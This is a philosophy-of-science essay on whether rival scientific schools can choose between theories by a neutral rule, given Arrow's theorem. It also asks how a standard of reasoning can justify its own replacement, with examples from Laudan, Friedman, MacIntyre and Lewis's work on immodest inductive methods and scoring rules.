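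Stegenga doubts that scientists often have even this much information. In the 1940s biologists disagreed about whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Scientists can probably rank theories by fruitfulness but not measure how much they differ. Measures of accuracy are partly conventional, because one can add up either the squares of a theory's errors or their fourth powers, and the choice can reverse a ranking. For example, a theory with errors of 2, 2 and 2 does worse than one with errors of 3, 1 and 1 by squares (12 against 11) but better by fourth powers (48 against 83).

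Okasha's other example was Bayesian reasoning, where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because probabilities are comparable numbers. Stegenga asked what role this leaves for Kuhn's values. If they help to set the priors, as Salmon thought, some rule must turn several rankings into one set of probabilities, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replied that he had only wanted to show that the theorem can be avoided in some cases, and that he and Stegenga hardly disagree.

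I would put more weight on a point that Okasha made himself in 2011.

With richer information, many rules are acceptable, and Arrow's conditions don't determine which one to use. Scientists who avoid Arrow's impossibility result this way face Kuhn's problem again, unless they find further conditions that only one rule satisfies.

### Rankings that could not have been different

Michael Morreau disputes the first of Arrow's conditions. Unlike a voter's preferences, a theory's simplicity can't change. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's in some definite sense, no possible evidence would have reversed that ranking, so it is unreasonable to demand a rule that could handle the reversal. Rankings by accuracy could have been different, because other data would have favoured other theories.

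Okasha largely accepted this criticism but argued that the threat remains, since versions of Arrow's theorem hold for many restricted sets of rankings. Morreau had already conceded in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013) that such theorems still constrain theory choice to some extent. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* reports Nguyen's 2019 claim that the restriction Morreau describes does leave room for rules that meet the other conditions.

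Such rules are easy to construct, though they aren't attractive. Suppose simplicity always ranks three theories A, B, C, from most to least simple, while accuracy may rank them in any order. One rule puts A first and orders B and C by accuracy. Another puts C last and orders A and B by accuracy. Both respect unanimity and independence, and neither has a dictator. But if accuracy ranks the theories C, B, A, the first rule picks A and the second picks B. The first rule always picks the simplest theory, however poorly it fits the data. Okasha reports John Weymark's related result that if there are two values, one fixed in this way, and no ties, then any three theories include at least one pair whose order depends on a single value.

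Morreau's objection therefore allows for rules, but it doesn't make any of them neutral. People who value simplicity have a reason to propose the first rule, which their opponents have reason to reject.

Davide Rizza, in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014), agrees with Okasha that the problem comes from missing information but disagrees about where that information is lost. According to the summary in Gaertner and Wüthrich's *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* (2015), he proposes that a rule for three theories should use each value's whole ranking instead of breaking it into pairs. The three rankings in the cycle place each theory first once, second once and third once, so the natural result is a three-way tie, which is neutral but does not help the scientists choose.

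### A common set of grades

Gaertner and Wüthrich propose that a scientist give every theory a verdict on every value, from "very high" through "high", "satisfactory" and "just sufficient" to "insufficient". The verdicts are worth five points down to one, and the theory with the highest total wins. A verdict must mean the same for every value, so "just sufficient" simplicity counts exactly as much as "just sufficient" accuracy. The scientist decides what earns each verdict based on her project. A particle physicist might call a theory's accuracy high if its predictions match the data to a certain number of decimal places, while a sociologist might ask only that a theory reflect what people said in interviews.

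The procedure satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to scores, but the two schools would disagree about the verdicts. In Gaertner and Wüthrich's example, Anna and Peter rank two theories identically on three criteria, with the first theory better on one and the second better on the other two. Anna uses three grades, and her totals for the theories are 5 and 5, so she is indifferent. Peter uses two grades, and his totals are 4 and 5, so he prefers the second theory.

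Gaertner and Wüthrich's treatment of consistency is also hard to call neutral. A theory gets the top verdict if it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories, and otherwise it gets the bottom one. Copernicus's theory contradicted the accepted physics of a stationary earth, so it would start four points behind a rival that did not, which is the largest gap that any one value can create. A Copernican would object that the accepted physics was part of what was in dispute. Gaertner and Wüthrich could reply that they never meant to settle such cases, because they explicitly set aside disputes in which the schools have different standards or different problems to solve.

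In the working paper *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) keeps the grades but drops the points. He objects that nobody can justify making "excellent" worth ten points and "very good" seven, and that one mistaken grade can change a total. He uses majority judgement, a method that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates. A theory's overall grade is its median grade, the middle one when its grades are put in order. If two theories have the same median, the grades on either side of it break the tie. The theory for which these grades are higher wins or, failing that, the one for which they are closer together.

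Infinitely many rules satisfy his first eight conditions, which include a version of independence. He then adds a condition meant to limit the effect of errors. If A comes out ahead of B, an exaggerated grade from a value that already favours B should neither improve B's overall grade nor worsen A's. No rule satisfies this condition for all pairs of theories. If it applies only to pairs on which the values are sharply opposed, majority judgement is the only rule that satisfies all nine conditions.

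This is the nearest any of the replies comes to a unique procedure. Yet it still needs weights. Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer around 1600 who gives these grades:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

Both medians are "good", and Ptolemy wins the tie-break because his grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. An astronomer who thinks simplicity deserves double weight will not regard the first result as neutral. She might also reject the tie-break, since preferring evenly good theories to uneven ones is itself a cautious standard.

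A community must also choose how to combine its scientists' grades. It can work out each scientist's overall grade for a theory and then take the median across scientists, or it can take the median across scientists for each value and then combine those medians. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists and three values in which the same grades favour one theory under the first method and its rival under the second. He recommends the first as the default because it lets scientists use their own criteria. The second suits a funding agency that has defined the criteria for everyone and wants to give reasons for its decision. He presents the framework as a precise version of Kuhn's view that there is no unique algorithm, not as a refutation of it.

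### Giving up on a complete ranking

Some replies don't aim for neutrality. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, argue that the threat disappears if we take seriously the role Kuhn gave to subjective elements. Seamus Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, avoids Okasha's conclusion with a more nuanced account of what scientific rationality requires. Such replies may well show that an individual scientist can choose a theory rationally without a rule that everyone must share. But they don't give her a reason that her opponent has to accept, and the more her choice depends on subjective elements, the less it can serve as a verdict on his choice.

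One neutral rule survives Arrow's theorem. It ranks one theory above another only when the first ranks higher on every value, and otherwise leaves them unranked. The rule respects unanimity and independence, works for any combination of rankings and has no dictator. This is possible because it doesn't rank every pair. Both schools can accept its verdicts whatever weights they use, provided they agree on the list of values and on how the theories rank on each. But it doesn't help with the cycle, with Ptolemy and Copernicus, or with any other case where the values conflict.

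Leaving two theories unranked matters more for some decisions than for others. Boyer-Kassem observes that a university can teach both and a funding agency can divide its money between them, but a scientist usually has to pick one to work on.

The schools could instead agree on a complete rule in advance, as voters do before an election. Voters can accept a rule partly because they don't yet know whom it will favour. If Morreau is right about simplicity, rival schools already know part of the result, because they can see which theory is simpler before any new data arrive. They can still bargain over the rule, and a school that has agreed to it has a reason to abide by the outcome. But that reason comes from the agreement and would be just as strong if the rule had picked the worse theory.

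## Can a standard give reasons for its own replacement?

Rival schools may lack a neutral rule, but a reasoner doesn't need one if her old standard gives her reasons to replace it. According to the six-step argument, this can't happen, because either the change fails by the old standard or she already distrusts that standard and can't rely on it. Medical researchers seem to have avoided both problems. They once tested a drug by comparing patients who got it with patients who got nothing. Then they learned that patients often improve just because they believe they are being treated, so they started giving the comparison group a dummy pill. Later they learned that doctors who know which patients have the real drug can influence the results, so they stopped telling the doctors too. Each time, they adopted a stricter rule because of something they had learned while following the looser one.

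The philosopher of science Larry Laudan used this example in *Science and Values* (1984). It is an easy case because the researchers' goal, to know whether the drug works, stayed the same throughout. Laudan thought scientists can also have good reasons for changing their goals.

### Theories, methods and aims

Laudan distinguishes theories about the world, methods for testing them, and the aims that the methods serve. Sankey (1996) explains in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* that many earlier philosophers had ranked these in a hierarchy. On that view, scientists use shared methods to settle disputes about facts and shared aims to settle disputes about methods, but they have no way to settle disputes about aims. Laudan replaced the hierarchy with a network in which theories, methods and aims can each support the others. A discovery can show that a method doesn't serve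 its aim, as the dummy pills did, and the failure of every available method can show that an aim is out of reach. Scientists can revise any part of the network, but they revise one part at a time and judge the revision by the parts they are holding fixed.

His main example is a rule against unobservable entities. Most eighteenth-century natural philosophers thought science should generalise from observations and not speculate about things nobody could observe. David Hartley, Georges Lesage and Roger Boscovich broke the rule. Lesage, for instance, explained gravity by streams of tiny particles that strike bodies from every side. Nobody could arrive at such particles by generalising from observations, so one could only suppose that they exist, work out what would follow, and check whether it happens. According to Iranzo (1995), in *Epistemic Values in Science*, the three men kept their theories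 and developed this method to support them, although it clashed with the accepted aims of science and put them somewhat at odds with their colleagues.

By the early nineteenth century, some of the best theories in physics broke the rule against guessing about hidden things. The wave theory of light, for example, then required an invisible medium for the waves. John Herschel and William Whewell pointed out that scientists professed one set of aims but preferred theories that fitted another. Herschel and Whewell still judged these theories to be good, because they explained and predicted what people could observe, so they gave up the rule. The success of these theories was also evidence against the rule for anyone who had followed it because they believed that guesses about hidden things never produce good theories.

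But a clash between a rule and a theory doesn't show which is at fault. Iranzo compares it to a warning light that signals a problem without showing where it is. A strict empiricist in 1830 could have kept the rule and treated the medium as a device for calculating. That position would have had some merit, since physicists later kept the waves and dropped the medium.

Laudan's more direct test is that nobody should pursue an aim without some grounds for thinking it achievable. He uses it to reject infallible knowledge as an aim, because scientific laws cover infinitely many cases and we can check only some of them. He also rejects simplicity, because its admirers can't say clearly what it is, and truth, because we can't tell when a theory is true. Iranzo agrees about infallible knowledge but disputes the other two. If people mean several things by simplicity, scientists can assess each of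 them separately. And truth may be worth pursuing even if no theory is ever completely true, just as equality is a reasonable political aim although no society fully achieves it.

The same approach applies to the quarrel over gravity. Followers of Descartes rejected attraction at a distance because they found it unintelligible. Laudan says that by the 1740s they could not convincingly show that action by contact was any more intelligible. Their standard of intelligibility therefore no longer favoured their own physics, and they could see this without first becoming Newtonians.

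### Does progress need a fixed point?

The philosopher John Worrall objected that Laudan's model "collapses into relativism", as Sankey reports. If every principle for evaluating theories can change, a physicist who says that her subject has improved since 1700 can mean only that it has improved by the standards she happens to hold now. Someone with other standards could deny it, and neither would be mistaken. Worrall concluded that some core of principles must stay the same throughout the history of science.

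Laudan replied that a method isn't justified by staying the same. Even if people had always reasoned in one way, a relativist could still ask why it is a good way. But if scientists can show that some methods work better than others, it doesn't matter how recent those methods are. Worrall answered that nobody can meet the relativist's demand in full, because every justification rests on something else that needs one. Sooner or later, he thought, we must "stop arguing and 'dogmatically' assert certain basic principles of rationality".

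Laudan had already tried to deal with this regress. He reads a methodological rule as a claim about means and ends. Karl Popper's rule against ad hoc hypotheses, for example, becomes the claim that avoiding them is the way to get very risky theories. Experience can count for or against such claims, and Laudan proposes a principle for weighing it. If one way of acting has consistently promoted an aim and its rival has failed to, we should assume the first is more likely to promote that aim in future. He thinks that philosophers of all the main schools accept this principle, and that no general rule is sound if this one isn't. Sankey grants that a sceptic can still ask for its justification, but he thinks scientists may ignore the request, since they don't meet such demands anywhere else. He concludes that Laudan can withstand the charge of relativism.

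Laudan and Worrall disagree less about the regress than their tone suggests. Laudan is right that a standard isn't justified by being permanent. But his principle of evidence looks much like the fixed core that Worrall wanted. Sankey says the principle could in theory be revised, but it is hard to imagine an experience that would give someone a reason to stop learning from experience.

Laudan's account has more difficulty with aims. His principle compares two methods of reaching the same aim, so a physicist can use it to decide which of two methods predicts better, but not whether to give up the search for mechanisms for the sake of prediction. Sankey says in a note that scientists can assess aims rationally too. Laudan's tests for this rule out aims that are impossible, obscure, or such that no one could detect their achievement, but two conflicting aims can easily pass them all.

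Piecemeal revision makes the trouble worse, because a series of small changes can add up to one that nobody would have approved. Suppose that mathematicians let a computer do their long multiplications because it makes fewer mistakes, then let it check thousands of similar cases for the same reason, and so on until they accept proofs that no one can read. They judge each change by commitments they still hold. But those who approved the first change might have refused to go straight to the last. Whether the whole series was progress depends on whether one judges it by the aims of the first mathematicians or the last, and Laudan's model favours the aims people hold now, as Worrall complained.

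### What survives a deep revolution

How much a reasoner can hold fixed depends on the depth of the change. In *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, Ernan McMullin sorts the revolutions that Kuhn described by depth. The discovery of X-rays was shallow, because physicists changed their expectations of one kind of laboratory equipment but kept both electromagnetic theory and their ways of assessing theories. The replacement of phlogiston by oxygen went further and gave chemists a new theory and new problems. Even so, McMullin thinks both sides applied much the same criteria, perhaps with different weights. He calls a revolution "deep" only if it changes what counts as good evidence or a good theory. His one clear case took a century and a half, from Copernicus to Newton. Galileo and his allies relied on measurement, mathematics and idealised situations in ways that followers of Aristotle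 considered illegitimate.

According to McMullin, predictive accuracy and explanatory power remained values of science even through this change. He regards them as goals that partly define science, so anyone who gave up accurate prediction would no longer be doing science. Other values, such as consistency, unifying power and the absence of ad hoc features, are means to these goals. Scientists can test a means by checking its record or by working out why theories with that feature should predict or explain better. They can also learn about the goals themselves. Astronomers long thought they could not achieve both, because the geometry that predicted the planets' positions didn't explain their motions. McMullin says the Copernican revolution showed that the two goals are compatible, which nobody could have known in advance.

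Shared values let Galileo attack Aristotle's physics in its own terms before he offered an alternative. His best-known argument starts from Aristotle's claim that heavier bodies fall faster. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, it should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Even a philosopher who disapproved of mathematics in physics could see the problem, because he too wanted his physics to be consistent.

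Explanatory power is a weaker link between old and new standards because, as McMullin admits, ideas of what counts as an explanation change along with theories. Newtonians and followers of Descartes both wanted explanations, but they disagreed about whether an attraction with no known mechanism could provide one. So the two sides in the deepest revolutions may share little beyond a wish for theories that are consistent and predict well.

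An old standard can also exclude good evidence for its replacement. The natural philosophers of Galileo's day expected a demonstration, a strict proof, and were not yet used to arguing from probabilities. Galileo therefore had to present his case for the earth's motion as a demonstration for them to take it seriously, but he didn't have one. In McMullin's view, he had a good argument of a kind that his critics had not yet learned to value.

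### Reaching a new framework from inside the old one

Michael Friedman's *Dynamics of Reason* (2001) deals with changes so large that people who hold the old view can't at first treat the new one as a possibility. He argues that some principles, which he calls "constitutive", have to be in place before anyone can test a law. For example, Newton's law of gravity describes how strongly bodies accelerate towards each other, and it has no definite meaning without a mathematics of changing speeds and laws of motion that describe what force does. Scientists can't simply check constitutive principles against the facts one by one, because they use those principles to decide what the facts would have to be. But they can replace the principles, as Einstein did.

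Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) treats gravity as curvature of space and time. A physicist in 1700 could not have considered and rejected it, because he had neither the mathematics of curved spaces nor any idea how to connect it with falling bodies. Friedman traces the steps that led to the theory to explain how physicists two centuries later could come to see it as a reasonable option.

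Physicists had known since Galileo that all bodies fall equally fast if nothing slows them. Newton had treated this as a fact about gravity. Einstein noticed that it makes gravity indistinguishable from acceleration within a small closed room. If someone pulls the room upwards through empty space, everything inside drops to the floor together. He made the familiar fact a basic principle. He then considered a spinning disc. According to his special theory of relativity, which many physicists had accepted by then, a measuring rod shrinks in the direction of its motion. Rods laid around the rim shrink, while rods laid along a diameter don't, so more rods fit around the rim than Euclid's geometry allows. If the rim moves at 60% of the speed of light, each rod there shrinks to 0.8 of its length, and someone on the disc who measures the rim and divides by the diameter gets π/0.8, or about 3.93.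 She also feels a force pulling her outwards, which she may regard as gravity, so gravity and non-Euclidean geometry appear together.

Philosophy also contributed. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that geometry depends on how rigid bodies behave, and Henri Poincaré answered that people choose a geometry by convention. They did not settle the matter, but Friedman thinks their debate made it possible to ask whether measuring rods might reveal a different geometry. A physicist who knew all this could reach Einstein's framework by extending ideas he already had. He could also see that the new equations give almost the same results as Newton's when gravity is weak and speeds are low, so he would keep most of what he had learned.

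Friedman's argument shows that the new framework is reasonable to consider, not that it is better. A follower of Poincaré could still say that the disc distorts the rods and that space is Euclidean. Someone who rejected special relativity would not even accept the premises of the disc argument. To show that the new framework was better, physicists needed results that mattered to both sides, and Mercury's orbit provided one. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could account for, and Einstein's theory gave the right figure.

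### Explaining why the old view failed

Newtonians themselves found that Mercury's orbit was a problem by their own standards. Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor think such problems can settle a dispute between outlooks that don't share a complete set of criteria.

MacIntyre's *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, first published in 1977, begins with everyday cases. A man believes his employers value him highly, and they suddenly fire him. He has to give up that belief, but he must also doubt the way he reads people, which led him to it. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis and also gives the example of Hamlet, who comes home and can't make sense of what his family has done. To get out of such a crisis, a person needs a new account of events that explains both why it was sensible to hold the old beliefs and how they misled him so badly.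 The employee might learn that the firm had long been in trouble and that his managers had orders to keep everyone cheerful. He would then know why their praise had fooled him and which signs to look for in his next job.

MacIntyre thinks scientists get out of crises in the same way. A successful theory explains why their predecessors' views were credible and why they must now abandon or modify those views. Copernicus's theory did this for Ptolemy's, in which it was a coincidence that the planets' wobbles matched. McMullin reports Kepler's observation that, for every planet, one of Ptolemy's circles took exactly a year to turn. This was because astronomers had been adding the earth's motion to that of every planet. That explanation shows a follower of Ptolemy both what was wrong with the system and why it had predicted so well.

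In a later book, *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argued that resolving a crisis in a tradition requires solving the problems that had defeated the tradition, explaining why it could not solve them before, and preserving some continuity with its central beliefs. Sometimes people find the solution in a rival tradition. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) points out that converting to that rival can then be a move towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational choice.

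In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor explains why this may succeed where a search for criteria fails. People usually take criteria to be considerations that both sides have to acknowledge and that are enough to show which side is right. In a deep dispute, no consideration meets both conditions. Taylor suggests comparing the move from the first view to the second with the move back. The second view is better if people can convincingly describe the move to it as a gain in understanding but can't give an equally plausible account of the move back as a gain.

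He also thinks that people sometimes recognise a gain directly. For example, a man can't decide whether he loves a woman, because he resents her and assumes that nobody both loves and resents the same person. When he sees that the assumption is wrong, he trusts his new view of himself over the old one. He trusts it because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion, not because he scored the two views against a list.

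Taylor calls this *ad hominem* reasoning, meaning arguing from what the other person already accepts, not insulting them. Galileo's argument about the stones suggests that such reasoning can reach a radical conclusion, contrary to a common objection that Taylor acknowledges. It starts from what Aristotle's followers believed and forces them to give up one of the main laws of their physics.

A more serious worry is that the people whose standards prevailed also write the history of the change. MacIntyre himself says that a new theory brings new standards for judging the past, so it isn't surprising if the past looks worse by them. *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (2000) argues that all the evidence Taylor draws from transitions is compatible with thorough relativism, and that even if his arguments worked, they would not show that someone who kept rejecting the new view was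 irrational.

Comparing the story with its reverse partly answers the worry, because the losing side also gets to tell its story. A follower of Aristotle might say that physicists stopped asking what things are for, and so gained better predictions but lost an understanding of nature. Taylor replies that the new science also let people do things they had never been able to do. People in every age have needed to get things done, so even a follower of Aristotle has to give some explanation of that success. This seems right, but it shows only that the new physicists had learned something about how bodies move, not that they were right to stop asking about purposes.

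### A checklist, and a test on proofs

Together these accounts suggest five conditions under which people who hold an old standard have good reason to replace it:

1. They can reach the new standard by steps that make sense from where they are.
2. They recognise a problem by the old standard, and have tried and failed to solve it.
3. The new standard lets them solve it, and they can tell by some value that they held before the change and still hold.
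4. Someone can explain why the old standard failed at this problem and why it worked well elsewhere.
5. Nobody can give an equally good account on which going back would be an improvement.

Mathematicians are being asked to accept computer-checked proofs that no one can follow. Suppose first that they insist on human referees only to keep out errors. Computer checking should not seem strange to them, because it applies familiar rules of logic, one inference at a time. After four years, twelve referees could not fully vouch for the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales's formal version solved this problem by the referees' own values, since they too had wanted every inference to be correct. Human referees struggle with such proofs because they get tired and skip steps that look obvious, which does little harm in a proof of ten pages but a lot in one of several hundred. Mathematicians could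 test this explanation by planting errors in long proofs and counting how many the referees find.

The last condition is only partly met. Someone who returned to human referees for checking inferences would need evidence that they catch mistakes the kernel misses. But a kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant, as the dispute over Connes's conjecture shows. A journal that had relied on kernels for everything could fairly call it an improvement to have people read the statements again. The checklist therefore supports having machines check the inferences and people check what the theorem says, which is a narrower change than the one proposed.

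Now suppose that the mathematicians insist on human readers because they want somebody to understand why the theorem is true. Nobody does, which is a problem by their old standard, and the new standard doesn't solve it. Supporters of the new standard say that this was never a problem, or at least no reason to withhold acceptance. The third condition then can't be applied, so the checklist doesn't settle which standard to accept. Chemists were in a similar position when they stopped expecting a theory to explain why metals resemble one another. The two sides in such a dispute disagree about whether the field has abandoned a real problem or was right to move past it.

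People can sometimes show that a problem was misconceived by using only what their opponents accept. Descartes's followers lost much of their case against Newton when they could not show that contact was more intelligible than attraction. Supporters of machine checking might try something similar by pointing out that a referee can verify every line of a long proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true. That is a good argument against line-by-line reading as a way to understand a proof, but it is not a reason to stop wanting to understand it. Someone who wants that understanding could instead demand a better kind of explanation from authors.

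The checklist also gives no reason to switch standards when nothing has gone wrong. A mathematician whose field has only short proofs may never meet a problem that her referees can't handle, so she fails the second condition even if the new standard would serve her better. The checklist also provides no way to weigh problems against each other. If a new standard solves one recognised problem and creates another, the people who hold the old one still have to decide which matters more.

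When people can judge a new standard by the old one, they may have to wait until somebody has tried the new one, because until then nobody has shown that it can solve the problem. They don't all have to adopt it to find out. Hales and his colleagues produced their formal proof while journals went on using referees, so other mathematicians could examine the result before changing their own rules.

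## Does a method of reasoning ever rate a rival above itself?

Before anyone has tried a standard of reasoning, people can only estimate how well it would do, and they need a standard to make that estimate. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis worked out what happens when people use a method of reasoning to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including that one.

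### Magazines that review magazines

Lewis defines an inductive method as a rule that assigns a probability to every hypothesis, given any evidence. Someone trusts a method if her degrees of belief follow it. She can use it to estimate quantities. If it gives a racehorse an even chance of running at 50 or at 60 kilometres an hour, her estimate of the horse's speed is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 kilometres an hour. A method's accuracy is also a quantity, so she can estimate it in the same way. Method A *recommends* method B if, by A's estimates, no rival is more accurate than B. A is *immodest* if it recommends itself.

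Lewis compares the situation to *Consumer Reports*, *Consumer Bulletin* and the rest each publishing a ranking of consumer magazines. A reader who wanted to use the rankings to choose a magazine would first have to decide which magazine's ranking to trust.

Lewis calls a method of reasoning immodest if it rates no rival above itself. He concludes that a method must be immodest to be trusted stably, and compares one that isn't to a magazine that ranks a competitor above itself. A reader who trusts the magazine completely will follow its advice and buy the competitor, and if the competitor recommends a third magazine, she has to switch again. But immodesty isn't sufficient for stable trust. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". Her method is immodest, but that is no reason to trust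 it. A reasoner can rule out methods that aren't immodest, and must choose among the rest on other grounds.

If a method of reasoning rated a rival above itself, its own standards alone would give grounds for replacing it. How useful this is depends on how many methods rate a rival above themselves.

### How much to learn from ten balls

Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods that differ only in how cautiously they learn from experience. Imagine a bag of balls in *k* colours. Someone has drawn *s* balls, and *s*ᵢ of them have colour *i*. On Carnap's methods, the probability that another ball has colour *i* is

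(*s*ᵢ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ)

She reasons as if she had also seen λ imaginary balls, divided equally among the colours. Suppose the colours are red and blue, and eight of her ten balls are red. If λ is 0, her probability that another ball is red is 8/10, or 0.8. If λ is 2, it is 9/12, or 0.75, and if λ is 10, it is 13/20, or 0.65. The larger λ is, the closer her probability stays to 0.5 and the less she learns from her sample.

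Lewis measured accuracy as Carnap had, by a method's average squared error when someone uses it to estimate the proportions of the colours from small samples. On this measure, the best λ depends on how mixed the bag is. If *r*ᵢ is the true proportion of colour *i*, the best value is

λ = (1 − Σ*r*ᵢ²) / (Σ*r*ᵢ² − 1/*k*)

If all the balls have the same colour, the best λ is 0, because the first ball drawn shows the colour of the rest. If 80% are red and 20% blue, the best λ is 0.32/0.18, or about 1.8. If 60% are red and 40% blue, it is 24, because the bag is nearly even and small samples often make it look more lopsided than it is.

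She doesn't know the true proportions, so she has to use her own estimate of Σ*r*ᵢ², which depends on the λ she already has. Suppose the bag is very large, eight of her ten balls are red, and her λ is 10. Her estimate of the sum is then about 0.567, and by the formula she should switch to a λ of 6.5. If she does, her new estimate leads her to switch to 4.5, and then to about 3.5. She can stop switching only at about 2.5, where the probability of another red ball is 0.74. If she had started below 2.5, the formula would have given her a higher λ.

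Lewis proved that exactly one λ is immodest for any sample. At first this looks like a success, because a reasoner who has narrowed her choice to Carnap's family can use the methods to evaluate each other and be left with only one.

The surviving λ is sometimes absurd. If she has drawn a single ball and it is red, the only immodest λ is 0. The probability that any other ball is red is then (1 + 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, so after one observation she is certain that the next ball will be red. The same λ survives if she has drawn nothing, and it makes her certain that all the balls in the bag have the same colour. She would get to 0 in small steps. If the bag holds 100 balls, she has seen one red ball and her λ is 2, she should switch to 1.94, then to a slightly lower value, and keep lowering it as long as it is above 0.

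Each step looks harmless and follows the method she trusts at the time, yet she ends up certain of something she has hardly investigated. Lewis thought nobody could reasonably accept this result. He also refused to give up the immodesty requirement, because a person who wants accuracy and trusts her method has no excuse for ignoring its recommendations. He suggested looking outside Carnap's family of methods or, preferably, changing the measure of accuracy. Carnap had used squared error in estimating proportions without arguing for it, so Lewis thought it was the easiest thing to give up.

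### One survivor or no losers

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis made a conceptual error in setting up the equations. With the error corrected, he said, all the admissible methods in Carnap's family turn out to be immodest, so the criterion is "of no value".

The correction changes which cases go into the average. Lewis's measure averages over every sample of a given size that someone might draw from the bag, including samples that the evidence already rules out. A person who has drawn eight red balls and two blue ones therefore also counts how well each λ would do if she had drawn eight blue and two red. Spielman proposed that an estimate of accuracy should disregard circumstances that the evidence rules out, and Lewis's reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), describes this as a remedy. With that change, every λ is immodest on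 any evidence. Lewis had considered something similar in 1971, when he suggested averaging only over samples that include the one already drawn, but he noted that this would not help a person who had drawn nothing.

Predicting one more ball shows why disregarding those circumstances makes such a difference. The penalty for a prediction is the square of the gap between the announced probability and the outcome, with red counted as 1 and blue as 0. After eight red balls in ten, Ann, whose λ is 10, gives red a probability of 0.65. She calculates her expected penalty as 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275. Bob, whose λ is 2, announces 0.75, and Ann calculates his expected penalty as 0.2375. Bob calculates 0.1875 for himself and 0.1975 for Ann. Each expects the other's penalty to be exactly 0.01 higher, so neither has any reason to switch when they consider only the evidence they actually have.

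On Lewis's original measure of accuracy, the methods rule each other out until one remains, and that one may be bad. On Spielman's corrected measure, no method rules itself out, and the reasoner is left where she started. Spielman's measure seems more sensible for someone who wants to know what to believe now, because she can't make a mistake about a sample she knows she didn't draw.

### What counts as an error

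The squaring also matters. Suppose someone's probability that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7, and she considers what to announce. She could be penalised by the square of the gap between her announcement and the outcome, or by the gap itself. A third option is the logarithmic penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she announced for what actually happened. Her expected penalties are:

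| She announces | Squared error | Absolute error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

With squared error, she does best by announcing 0.7, her actual probability. In general, if her probability is *p* and she announces *x*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)². Her announcement doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if she announces *p*.

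With absolute error, she does best by announcing a probability of 1, so she expects someone who is certain of rain to be more accurate than she is, even though that person has no more evidence. If she trusts her own opinion and wants to minimise absolute error, Lewis's argument implies that she should become certain too. The same applies to anyone whose probability of rain is above 0.5, while anyone below 0.5 should become certain that it will stay dry. Nobody should change their mind about the weather for such a reason, so it seems better to blame the measure. Lewis preferred this kind of reply when his own argument led to certainty.

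Statisticians call a measure "strictly proper" if a person always expects to score best on it by announcing her own probability. Squared error and the logarithmic penalty are both strictly proper, so the person in the table ranks her own probability first on either measure, but her ranking of rivals can differ between them. By squared error, she regards 0.5 and 0.9 as equally bad. By the logarithmic penalty, she prefers 0.5, because that measure penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

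Under a strictly proper measure, every coherent reasoner (one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability) rates her own probabilities above any others. An incoherent reasoner can find that other probabilities score better than hers whatever happens. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5, which add up to more than 1. If it rains, her squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25, a total of 0.34, and if it stays dry they total 0.74. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would give totals of 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases. She can work this out without knowing whether it will rain, so she has a reason to change her probabilities that doesn't depend on her opinion about rain.

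Coherence is a weak requirement, though, because two coherent people can disagree about almost everything. If one gives rain a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.4, each expects the other's penalty to be 0.09 higher than her own. Comparing the penalties they expect for themselves, 0.21 and 0.24, doesn't settle the matter either, because that comparison always favours the most confident person. The fortune-teller would win it, because she is certain of her answers and therefore expects a penalty of 0.

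### A barometer and a better-informed friend

A reasoner who rates herself above everyone else with the same evidence can still want more evidence. Suppose the person who gives rain 0.7 can look at a barometer that forecasts correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it is going to rain. She gives a probability of 0.62 to it forecasting rain. If it does, her probability of rain will rise to about 0.90, and if it doesn't, her probability will fall to about 0.37. She doesn't know which way it will move, but she expects a squared error of about 0.14 after looking, compared with 0.21 if she announces 0.7 now.

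She can also prefer another person's opinion to her own. A friend who has seen the barometer and reasons exactly as she does has an expected penalty of 0.14, so she should adopt his probability if she can't see the barometer herself. Even if he is more cautious than she is, and announces only 0.8 when the barometer forecasts rain and 0.3 when it doesn't, she expects his penalty to be about 0.15, still much better than her own 0.21. She would do slightly better to ask him for the reading and work out the probability herself.

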